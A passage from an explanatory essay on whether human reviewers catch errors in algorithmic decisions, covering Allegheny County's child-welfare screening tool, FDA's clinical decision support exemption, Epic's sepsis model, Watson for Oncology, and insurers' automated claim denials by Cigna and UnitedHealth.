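Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of relying on the tool alone and investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. That policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points when workers made the decisions using the tool.

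The county then sent the researchers better data and different rules for selecting cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
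| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held in the new data, but the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers did not. The tool's accuracy was 51.0% against the workers' 46.5% in the original data, and 48.4% against 50.4% in the new data. The researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better. Both comparisons are uncertain anyway, because accuracy was measured partly by whether a child later entered foster care, and a decision to investigate affects that.

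The imaginary office would have investigated more families in total, which might by itself produce a larger gap, so Fogliato and colleagues had the tool choose the same number of reports as the workers had. The tool alone would then have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the rest, still a larger gap than the workers' 62% and 53%.

There is little sign that workers set out to offset the tool's bias. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers responded to score changes in much the same way for every racial group, and that the smaller gap came from their use of other information. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post on the Cheng study, describes a worker who looked at criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the present.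 If Black parents are more likely to have old records, ignoring those records narrows the gap without anyone intending it.

The workers look best when compared with a fully automated office, which the county never ran and says it does not want. But the gap hardly changed after the office adopted the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that the county introduced an algorithm and its call screeners ended up mitigating the algorithm's bias.

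The county disputes that the gap hardly changed. It cites a 2023 study in which Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan estimated that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among the children the county investigated, the gap in removals from home fell from 4.3 points to 1.2.

These results may be compatible with the others, because the racial gap in investigation rates can close among children with similar scores and remain the same overall. In an invented example, 60 of 100 Black children and 40 of 100 white children have high scores. Without the tool, workers investigate 65% of the high-scoring Black children, 55% of the high-scoring white children and 35% of everyone else, for a total of 53 Black children and 43 white children. With the tool, they investigate 75% of high-scoring children and 25% of the rest,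 regardless of race, and the totals are 55 and 45. Workers now treat children with the same score equally, but the overall gap is still 10 points, and whether this is fair depends on whether the scores are fair.

The studies also cover different periods. The data used by Fogliato and colleagues end at the end of 2017, and those used by Stapleton and colleagues end in 2018. The county's chart of the Rittenhouse results uses decisions from July 2019 to December 2020, made under a later version of the tool.

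Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, Stanford researchers hired by the county, estimated that the gap in investigations had shrunk by 32% and the gap in removals had disappeared. Neither change was statistically significant, but a reduction in the gap in opened cases was. The Rittenhouse study's estimates may well be right, but they did not come from outsiders, although the county describes the study as independent. Vaithianathan, who led the team that built the tool, and Putnam-Hornstein, a member of that team, co-wrote the study.

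A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, also found a smaller racial gap in investigations. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that, in a field experiment, access to scores reduced the gap among low-risk children, and suggests that a score may replace the stereotypes that workers otherwise rely on. If so, the tool and the workers can correct each other's errors.

### Who found the fault

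Cheng and colleagues write that the wrong scores began with the tool's introduction in August 2016 and continued until December 2017. Fogliato and colleagues write that the county discovered the fault, and they praise its openness. They do not explain how the county found the fault, and they do not credit the call workers with finding it. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault afterwards.

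Overrides would have been a poor way to find the fault. The screen showed a score without the facts behind it, so a wrong score looked the same as one the worker merely disagreed with. Workers were supposed to disagree sometimes and had no particular reason to report it. According to Cheng and colleagues, workers had to document their reasons only when they overrode a flag. But the fault often kept a flag from appearing and seldom produced a false one, so a worker who rightly investigated a family despite a misleadingly low score would not have had to document why.

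The workers' good decisions may have hidden the fault. They investigated the usual share of the children who should have had a flag, so a manager watching only the number of investigations would have noticed nothing unusual. This is a mild version of what Green fears, because review reduced the harm and with it one of the signs that something was wrong. It is not entrenchment, though, since the county fixed the queries and nothing suggests that it had knowingly left the fault alone because workers were compensating.

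De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have caught the fault if the screen had shown the values used to calculate the score. A worker who had just read about three earlier reports would probably notice a zero beside "previous reports". The researchers also warn that workers might have trusted those values and stopped opening the records, which would have made the fault more dangerous. Automatically comparing the live values with the stored records would avoid that risk, and would not depend on anyone disagreeing with a score.

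The county's 2024 summary describes interviews by Kawakami and colleagues with call screeners who did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some tried to understand the tool by rerunning it with slightly different information. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, and they felt the county discounted their feedback.

In 2018, Chouldechova and colleagues reported that supervisors had overridden about a quarter of the mandatory flags, and suggested that this was because staff were reluctant to trust ratings they could not explain. They may be right, but an agency that starts from this explanation will try to persuade its staff to trust the ratings, and is less likely to look for a fault in its software.

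### Later versions of the tool

In late 2018, the county replaced the first version with one that added birth records and no longer used public benefits as a predictor. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) attributes the change to an independent evaluation and a commitment to continuous improvement. Later versions also dropped the model that predicted whether a child would be reported again, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

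The county thus kept working on the algorithm while people reviewed its output, which counts against the strongest form of Green's argument. The county does not attribute these repairs to overrides, but it does say that front-line staff helped shape its policies on using the scores, so workers may have had some influence. The case for review in Allegheny rests on what workers did for individual children. We would need separate evidence to show that their overrides also improved the algorithm, such as a model change prompted by a pattern in the overrides.

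The county now plans to give call screeners feedback on when their overrides improve or weaken performance. This would address the lack of feedback that Berger and colleagues identified in laboratory studies. The same feedback could also be used to find where the model goes wrong, but the county presents it as guidance for the screeners.

The current rules also give the tool more influence over decisions. According to the 2024 summary, a report that scores 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the home, now falls under a "high-risk protocol", and the system selects an investigation by default. A report that scores 1 to 12, with no child under seven, falls under a "low-risk protocol", and the default is not to investigate. In both cases the screener sees the protocol's name instead of the score. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

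The low-risk protocol could make it harder to protect children if a similar fault occurred again. In 2016 and 2017, workers protected children with misleadingly low scores by investigating anyway, and there was no default against doing so. Now, if an eight-year-old's score wrongly fell to 10, the default would be not to investigate, and a supervisor would have to reverse it. Supervisors might still do so, but the study of the earlier fault cannot show how often, because the county had not yet introduced this default. But the protocol would also record each reversal, and a sudden increase could alert the county to a fault.

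### Critics and federal interest

In 2022 the Associated Press (AP) reported on research showing that the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" investigation. In corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, the tool flagged 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. The AP also reported that social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. County officials responded that workers could always override the tool.

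That answer is more convincing in Allegheny than it would have been in Poland, because the county's workers did depart from the scores. But it is still about the people who use the tool, when the question was about the tool itself. New York City's child-welfare agency uses a similar defence with less evidence. According to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*, the agency argues that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for employees to review.

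Some criticism concerns choices that call screeners cannot undo. ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* objects that the tool's designers made policy through technical decisions, such as giving screeners one result for a household instead of a score for each child. AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* summarises an ACLU analysis that also found higher scores for households with disabled residents. Screeners cannot discount a score for this if they don't know that disability raised it. Parents cannot challenge the score either, because the county does not tell families their scores, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. Larimer County, by contrast, planned to share scores with families.

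In October 2022, a Pittsburgh lawyer complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. An Associated Press report in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) covered the complaint and the department's interest in the tool. Another, in Youth Today, covered the Hackneys, whose seven-month-old daughter went into foster care after they took her to hospital with dehydration. They believe the tool assessed them. Even if it did, we cannot tell from their case how much the score mattered, because hospital staff may have reported a malnourished baby and a worker could have decided to investigate based on that report alone.

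*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an investigation by a group that campaigns against these tools, describes the federal inquiry as open since 2022 with no published findings. It also reports that Oregon ended its own screening tool, which Allegheny's had inspired, within weeks of the Associated Press investigation. Press attention may have ended the tool in Oregon, though it did not in Pennsylvania.

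Allegheny County still uses its tool. The county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The 2024 summary described the model more exactly, as predicting whether a judge will order the child's removal from home. That outcome depends on what officials do as well as on what happens to the child. A supervisor who takes the score as a direct measure of harm may be too reluctant to override it.

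PMC Intelligence Desk reports that a $6 million federal programme offers up to ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each for child-welfare agencies to try predictive analytics, including for decisions made when a call comes in. An agency that wants Allegheny's results would also need call workers who can open the original records, have time to read them and know how to judge a report without a score.

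## Sepsis alerts and the clinician exemption in US device law

Allegheny's call workers could check a family's records as well as its risk score, which helped them limit the damage when the scores were wrong. American device law gives software companies a reason to let clinicians make similar checks. A program does not count as a medical device if a doctor or nurse can independently review the basis for its recommendations and the program meets three other conditions. The developer then avoids the requirements that apply to devices before and after they go on sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

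### Four conditions for the exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the conditions. A program has to meet all four:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
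2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which data the program needs, how they built and tested it, and how it reached its recommendation for a particular patient. FDA also recommends that the program flag missing or unexpected data. This is close to what De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested for Allegheny's screen, and much more specific than a rule that only requires "human review".

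The exemption also rewards openness. Northpointe could keep its formula secret and still sell COMPAS to Wisconsin, whereas a medical developer who hides the basis of a recommendation may lose the exemption. But the condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians catch the program's errors. The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and the agency expects developers to test the software on users only "in some cases". The exemption could therefore have the effect the EDPS fears if a developer tests a product less because a clinician will check it. As a safeguard, the law lets the health secretary end the exemption for software that is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.

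### The 2022 guidance and its replacement

FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that it added conditions Congress had not written. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) asked what evidence FDA had reviewed on automation bias, and whether anyone had reported harm to patients. The question was fair, because the current guidance cites only a 2004 conference paper by Cummings for the claim that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

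FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, and made a minor correction on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls the lack of prior comment unusual for changes of this size. It quotes the FDA commissioner as saying the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The main beneficiaries are developers whose software recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). FDA still thinks such software fails the third condition, because a specific answer tends to direct the clinician's judgement. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. These products are still legally devices, so FDA could resume enforcement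 without an act of Congress.

| Software | FDA's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs and shows the doctor the studies behind the ranking | Not a device |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | A device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | A regulated device |
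| Ranks depression treatments without providing the full studies | A regulated device |
| Detects sepsis from a patient's records and alerts staff | A regulated device |

The revision leaves few parties obviously worse off. Software that analyses medical images has counted as a device for many years, and urgent alerts still do. FDA excludes urgent alerts from the exemption because it considers a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Bainbridge made much the same point about plant operators. FDA is stricter here than the legislators who accept any human reviewer, because it recognises a situation in which review is unlikely to work.

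### A score every 15 minutes

Epic Systems sells the electronic record system that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses information in the record to score a patient's risk of sepsis and updates the score every 15 minutes. The system alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Staff can then examine the patient, order tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert.

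The model had no FDA review or outside testing before its release, and no independent body monitored it across hospitals, according to STAT's *Epic's AI shows need for stronger oversight* (2022). The lack of review does not show that the clinician exemption covered the model. FDA's current guidance suggests that it did not, since it lists sepsis alerts among its examples of devices. Epic also released the model four years before FDA issued its first final guidance. Healthcare Innovation quotes researchers who blamed "loose federal regulations" in general, along with the ease of adding the model to a system that hospitals already had.

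### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with patient outcomes for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. It counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

The model's AUC was 0.63, so it scored a patient who developed sepsis above an unaffected patient only about 63% of the time. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*.

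A nurse cannot tell from an AUC how often an alert is right. Wong and colleagues reported 2,552 stays with sepsis, of which the model missed 1,709, and alerts in 6,971 stays. The model therefore alerted in 843 stays with sepsis and 6,128 without it, so about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
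| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, but only 843 of them (about 12%) had sepsis. It still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

Rejecting bad alerts could help only with the 6,128 false alarms. In the 1,709 missed cases, the model raised no alert, so the patient depended on someone noticing the illness without it. Clinicians often do, and only 183 of the 843 patients with a correct alert had not already received timely antibiotics. The model therefore raised about 38 alerts for each patient who might have been treated sooner because of it.

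Part of the dispute with Epic was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis, but that it had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A hospital could have bought the model based on Epic's figures without learning how well it predicted the illness its doctors wanted to detect.

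### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after too many false or unhelpful ones. A nurse at Michigan who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time, so a manager who checked a sample of her dismissals might conclude that she was reviewing the alerts well.

A missed case can be fatal, while a false alarm may take a few minutes of staff time, so the two errors should not count equally. If they did, a model that never raised an alert would do better than this one, with 2,552 errors against 7,837 (1,709 missed cases and 6,128 false alarms). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research associating each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. If checking a patient takes ten minutes, 38 checks take a little over six hours. Many hospitals would gladly spend that time to treat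 one more patient in time, but getting staff to make the 38th check as carefully as the first is harder.

Wong and colleagues worked from recorded scores, so they could not measure how clinicians responded to alerts. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that doctors ignored the alerts and some hospitals turned them off. Where the model stays on, the false alarms continue, and the hospital appears to have a safety system that its doctors have stopped using.

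The model could still help in the right setting. Researchers at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in which clinicians and pharmacists could see the warnings for some emergency patients. MetroHealth reports that these patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who had usual care. This is stronger evidence of benefit than an AUC because it measures patient outcomes. But the trial covered only one emergency department, and the results may be due as much to the response MetroHealth organised, which included pharmacists, as to the model.

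### Epic's reply

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the Michigan researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning a hospital would normally do. A threshold of 6 might suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, while a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also argued that the 183 patients were the ones who mattered, since staff might otherwise have missed them.

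The second argument is reasonable, provided that staff respond to the alerts. The first is weaker because raising the threshold removes false alarms but cannot reduce the share of cases missed, which was already two-thirds. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which measures ranking across all thresholds.

Two years later Epic made the opposite complaint about another study. The study had found the model more accurate than older scoring systems at its highest thresholds, but it seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis". *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Epic's response that the threshold was several points higher than most hospitals used, which made the alerts late. Epic could be right both times, in which case a hospital would have to choose between many false alarms and late warnings.

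Warnings also come late because the first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Researchers who examined the scores of 77,000 patients warn that the model may be picking up clinicians' own suspicions (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Such an alert can seem to confirm a doctor's judgement when it only repeats it, much as the line-up in Detroit repeated the software's match. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two Texas emergency departments.

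### What led to the redesign

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital, while the second combines many decision trees and is trained on a hospital's own patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the current international definition of sepsis. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

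These changes closely match the critics' complaints, but Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work in February 2021, four months before the 2021 validation study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). If that is true, the study cannot have started the redesign, though it may have influenced the remaining 14 months of work before the release. STAT's *Epic's overhauled sepsis model* (2022) presents the new version as following its own reporter's investigations. Both sources have a stake in their accounts, since Epic would rather not credit its critics and STAT has reason to credit its journalism.

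Neither account mentions dismissed alerts. Epic said it saw opportunities to use new tools to serve its customers better. Customer complaints may have been among its reasons, especially if some customers were switching the model off, but no published record shows that Epic analysed which alerts clinicians had rejected. Such an analysis would have missed the model's most serious fault, its failure to flag 1,709 cases. The Michigan researchers found those cases by checking the outcomes of patients who had no alert.

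*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department that replaced its first sepsis alert because it raised so many false alarms that staff stopped engaging with it. The department set the new model's threshold to avoid alert fatigue, accepting that it would catch 76% of cases instead of the planned 80%. The people who built the new model knew that staff had given up on the first alert, and they could replace it. A nurse using Epic's model could reject an alert, but only a distant company could change how the model worked.

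### The second version

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
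|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The new version did better than the old one on every measure at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Even at MetroHealth, where the AUC is excellent, roughly four in five alerts are false because sepsis is rare. It affects about 180 of every 10,000 visits in the analysis. The model catches 108 of those 180, but it also flags about 4% of the other 9,820, or nearly 400. A better model can reduce the number of false alarms, but reviewers will still face many of them as long as sepsis is rare.

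The figures also depend on whether researchers evaluate the model per hospital stay or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the new version an AUC of 0.86 per stay but only 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay method can use a patient's highest score from the stay, while the per-prediction method tests each score when it appears, which is closer to what a nurse has to judge. In the four-system study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which would reduce the number of alerts but not make the remaining ones more accurate.

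The study's results may slightly overstate the model's performance. Sepsis-3, as applied in the study, requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction come true. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely. The study did not test whether the new version saves lives.

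Epic told the researchers that 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. This comes closer to entrenchment than anything Epic did, because many customers had not adopted a better version that already existed. Their reasons are unclear, and nobody seems to have asked them. Training the new model on local data takes work, and some hospitals may not have tested the old one well enough to know what they would gain by switching. Others may think that clinicians are coping with the old model's false alarms, which is the reason we would expect from Green's argument.

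In 2026 FDA cleared a competing sepsis alert, TREWS, which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed, according to PulmCCM's *FDA clears a slightly better sepsis*. Mayo Clinic Platform says that clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of them. The 89% is far higher than one would expect from doctors who had learned to ignore alerts. The 38% and the 12% at Michigan measure different things, but staff probably pay more attention to an alert that they find right more than a third of the time.

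### Watson for Oncology

Doctors have little time to act on a sepsis alert, but an oncologist choosing a treatment may have days. IBM's Watson for Oncology suggested treatments for individual cancer patients and left the decision to their doctors. The EDPS cites it as a warning against relying on reviewers.

The best-known evidence comes from internal IBM presentations that Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz described in STAT in July 2018. The presentations referred to "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and criticised IBM's training of the system on a small number of invented patients instead of real records. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had supplied the recommended treatments. In one case, Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. The hospital said this was a test with a hypothetical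 patient. The report is therefore good evidence that Watson made dangerous suggestions, but it does not show that a patient received one of those treatments because a doctor failed to object.

An experienced oncologist would probably have rejected that drug at once. Subtler disagreements are harder to judge, because a doctor in another country could not easily tell whether an unfamiliar suggestion was a mistake or the New York hospital's preference. Watson's promised benefits were also greatest for hospitals with few cancer specialists, whose doctors were least able to correct it.

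FDA's current guidance does not mention Watson, but it allows software that ranks chemotherapy drugs to qualify for the exemption. In FDA's example, the doctor sees the full studies behind the ranking, how closely they match the patient, and the warnings on each drug's label. A warning about bleeding would have been useful in the lung cancer case. Displaying the studies would have been harder for Watson, because much of its advice came from a few doctors' judgement.

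## Physician review of insurers' algorithmic denials

A doctor who reviews claims for an American health insurer usually never meets the patient and works for the company that would have to pay, whereas an oncologist who used Watson knew the patient and could take days to decide. Many states nevertheless rely on the insurer's doctor as a safeguard, requiring one to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

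Cigna's PxDx software checks a bill after treatment, while UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care. Both companies deny that the software makes the decision.

### Matching codes at Cigna

PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica's reporting and the company's own explanation, published by Cigna, agree on most of the steps:

1. A doctor treats the patient and sends Cigna a bill, with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
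2. The software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that procedure. The list for a vitamin D test has more than 200 diagnoses.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign a denial.

Cigna and some of its former doctors disagree about the last step, physician review. The former doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds. Cigna says that a physician reviews each claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

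Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, said Cigna wanted it because refusing a claim for a cheap test usually cost more than paying it. A nurse screened each claim and a medical director reviewed it, which could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to PxDx. It had previously paid every claim for the test, and expected to refuse more than 17,800 a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A conventional review would have cost more than that, so the saving depended on doctors doing very little review.

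A real review would therefore have protected patients even if the doctors were bad at finding errors, because Cigna would have had no financial reason to refuse such cheap claims. Crootof and colleagues use the term "friction" for this purpose of having a human in the loop.

### What 1.2 seconds allows

Internal documents obtained by ProPublica show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total, about 100 hours, would have been enough for five-minute reviews of only one claim in 250, with no time left for the others. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in two months, or nearly 3,000 per working day.

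Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It later said PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked this way. Patients had already received the treatment, and their doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Doctors in Cigna's network were not supposed to bill patients for a refused claim. These are good reasons to think the harm to each patient was usually small. But the automatically paid claims never reached a medical director, so the 94% figure does not show how carefully the medical directors reviewed the rest.

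Cigna also compared PxDx to the code checks that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, runs on its bills. According to ProPublica, Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded bills but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna could have told patients that two codes did not match, but it sent letters signed by a doctor saying that the test was "not medically necessary". The signature made a clerical mismatch look like a medical judgement, which is an example of what Green means by legitimisation.

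More review time would not have corrected every mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, but he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer decided in van Terheyden's favour seven months after the test. Michigan's fraud examiners had a similar problem, because an examiner who correctly applied a bad rule would repeat its mistake.

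### "Pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm to make the decisions. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

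Drozd also allowed a claim under an existing California rule that only a licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. At this stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna had broken the rule. He dismissed these claims for three patients, including the lead plaintiff, because Cigna provided evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills.

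If the allegations are true, PxDx ran for more than a decade while rules required a doctor's review, and those rules neither stopped the quick denials nor made Cigna examine its list. This gives Green some support, although several state regulators told ProPublica they wanted to look more closely at the practice. A regulator who knew the review times might have acted sooner.

In its reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, though it is not AI. That distinction could matter under a law that regulates only AI.

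The case is far from a verdict. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Both sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that Cigna respond in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

### Predicting days of care

UnitedHealth's nH Predict is used for patients who are still receiving care under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing facility, the program compares them with about six million others and estimates how many days of care they will need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

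Medicare rules require a physician or another suitable professional to review a denial made on medical grounds, so an algorithm's estimate does not end a patient's coverage by itself. Optum, a UnitedHealth company, told Becker's that staff used the tool only as a guide to the help a patient might need and based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Austria's employment service had similarly described its algorithm as a "second opinion".

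This defence is weaker if staff had to follow the estimate. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT found internal documents that set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 20-day stay, that is about five hours. If the target applied to the average stay instead, staff who gave one patient more time would have had to give another less. Either version would discourage a reviewer from overriding the estimate, even one who was sure it was wrong.

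The lead plaintiff in the case is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about nH Predict, including information on whether it had designed the tool to replace doctors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

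That August the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence only weeks before expert reports were due (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)). By late September the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients, or whether nH Predict had caused wrongful denials.

The plaintiffs in both lawsuits complain largely about who made the decision. The Lokken plaintiffs say they paid premiums for a proper review of their claims and got nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth could meet that objection by having doctors review each case more thoroughly, without improving nH Predict's estimates. The order to hand over documents may expose more of the program's faults than the plaintiffs need to prove for their contract claims.

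### What appeals reveal about errors

The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The outcomes of so few appeals do not establish the AI's overall error rate, although the lawsuit presents the 90% figure as that rate and social media posts have repeated the claim.

Suppose patients appealed 200 of 100,000 denials and won 180 of those appeals. The share of all denials that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 99.98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

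In general, if *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals they win, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then

error rate among denials = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

When *a* is 0.002, the result depends almost entirely on *u*, which nobody has measured. It may be lower than *r*, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, though someone too ill to appeal may have an equally strong case. The formula also counts every successful appeal as an error, although new medical records may have arrived after the denial. And it leaves out the nH Predict estimates that led to no denial, so even a known *u* would not give the algorithm's error rate.

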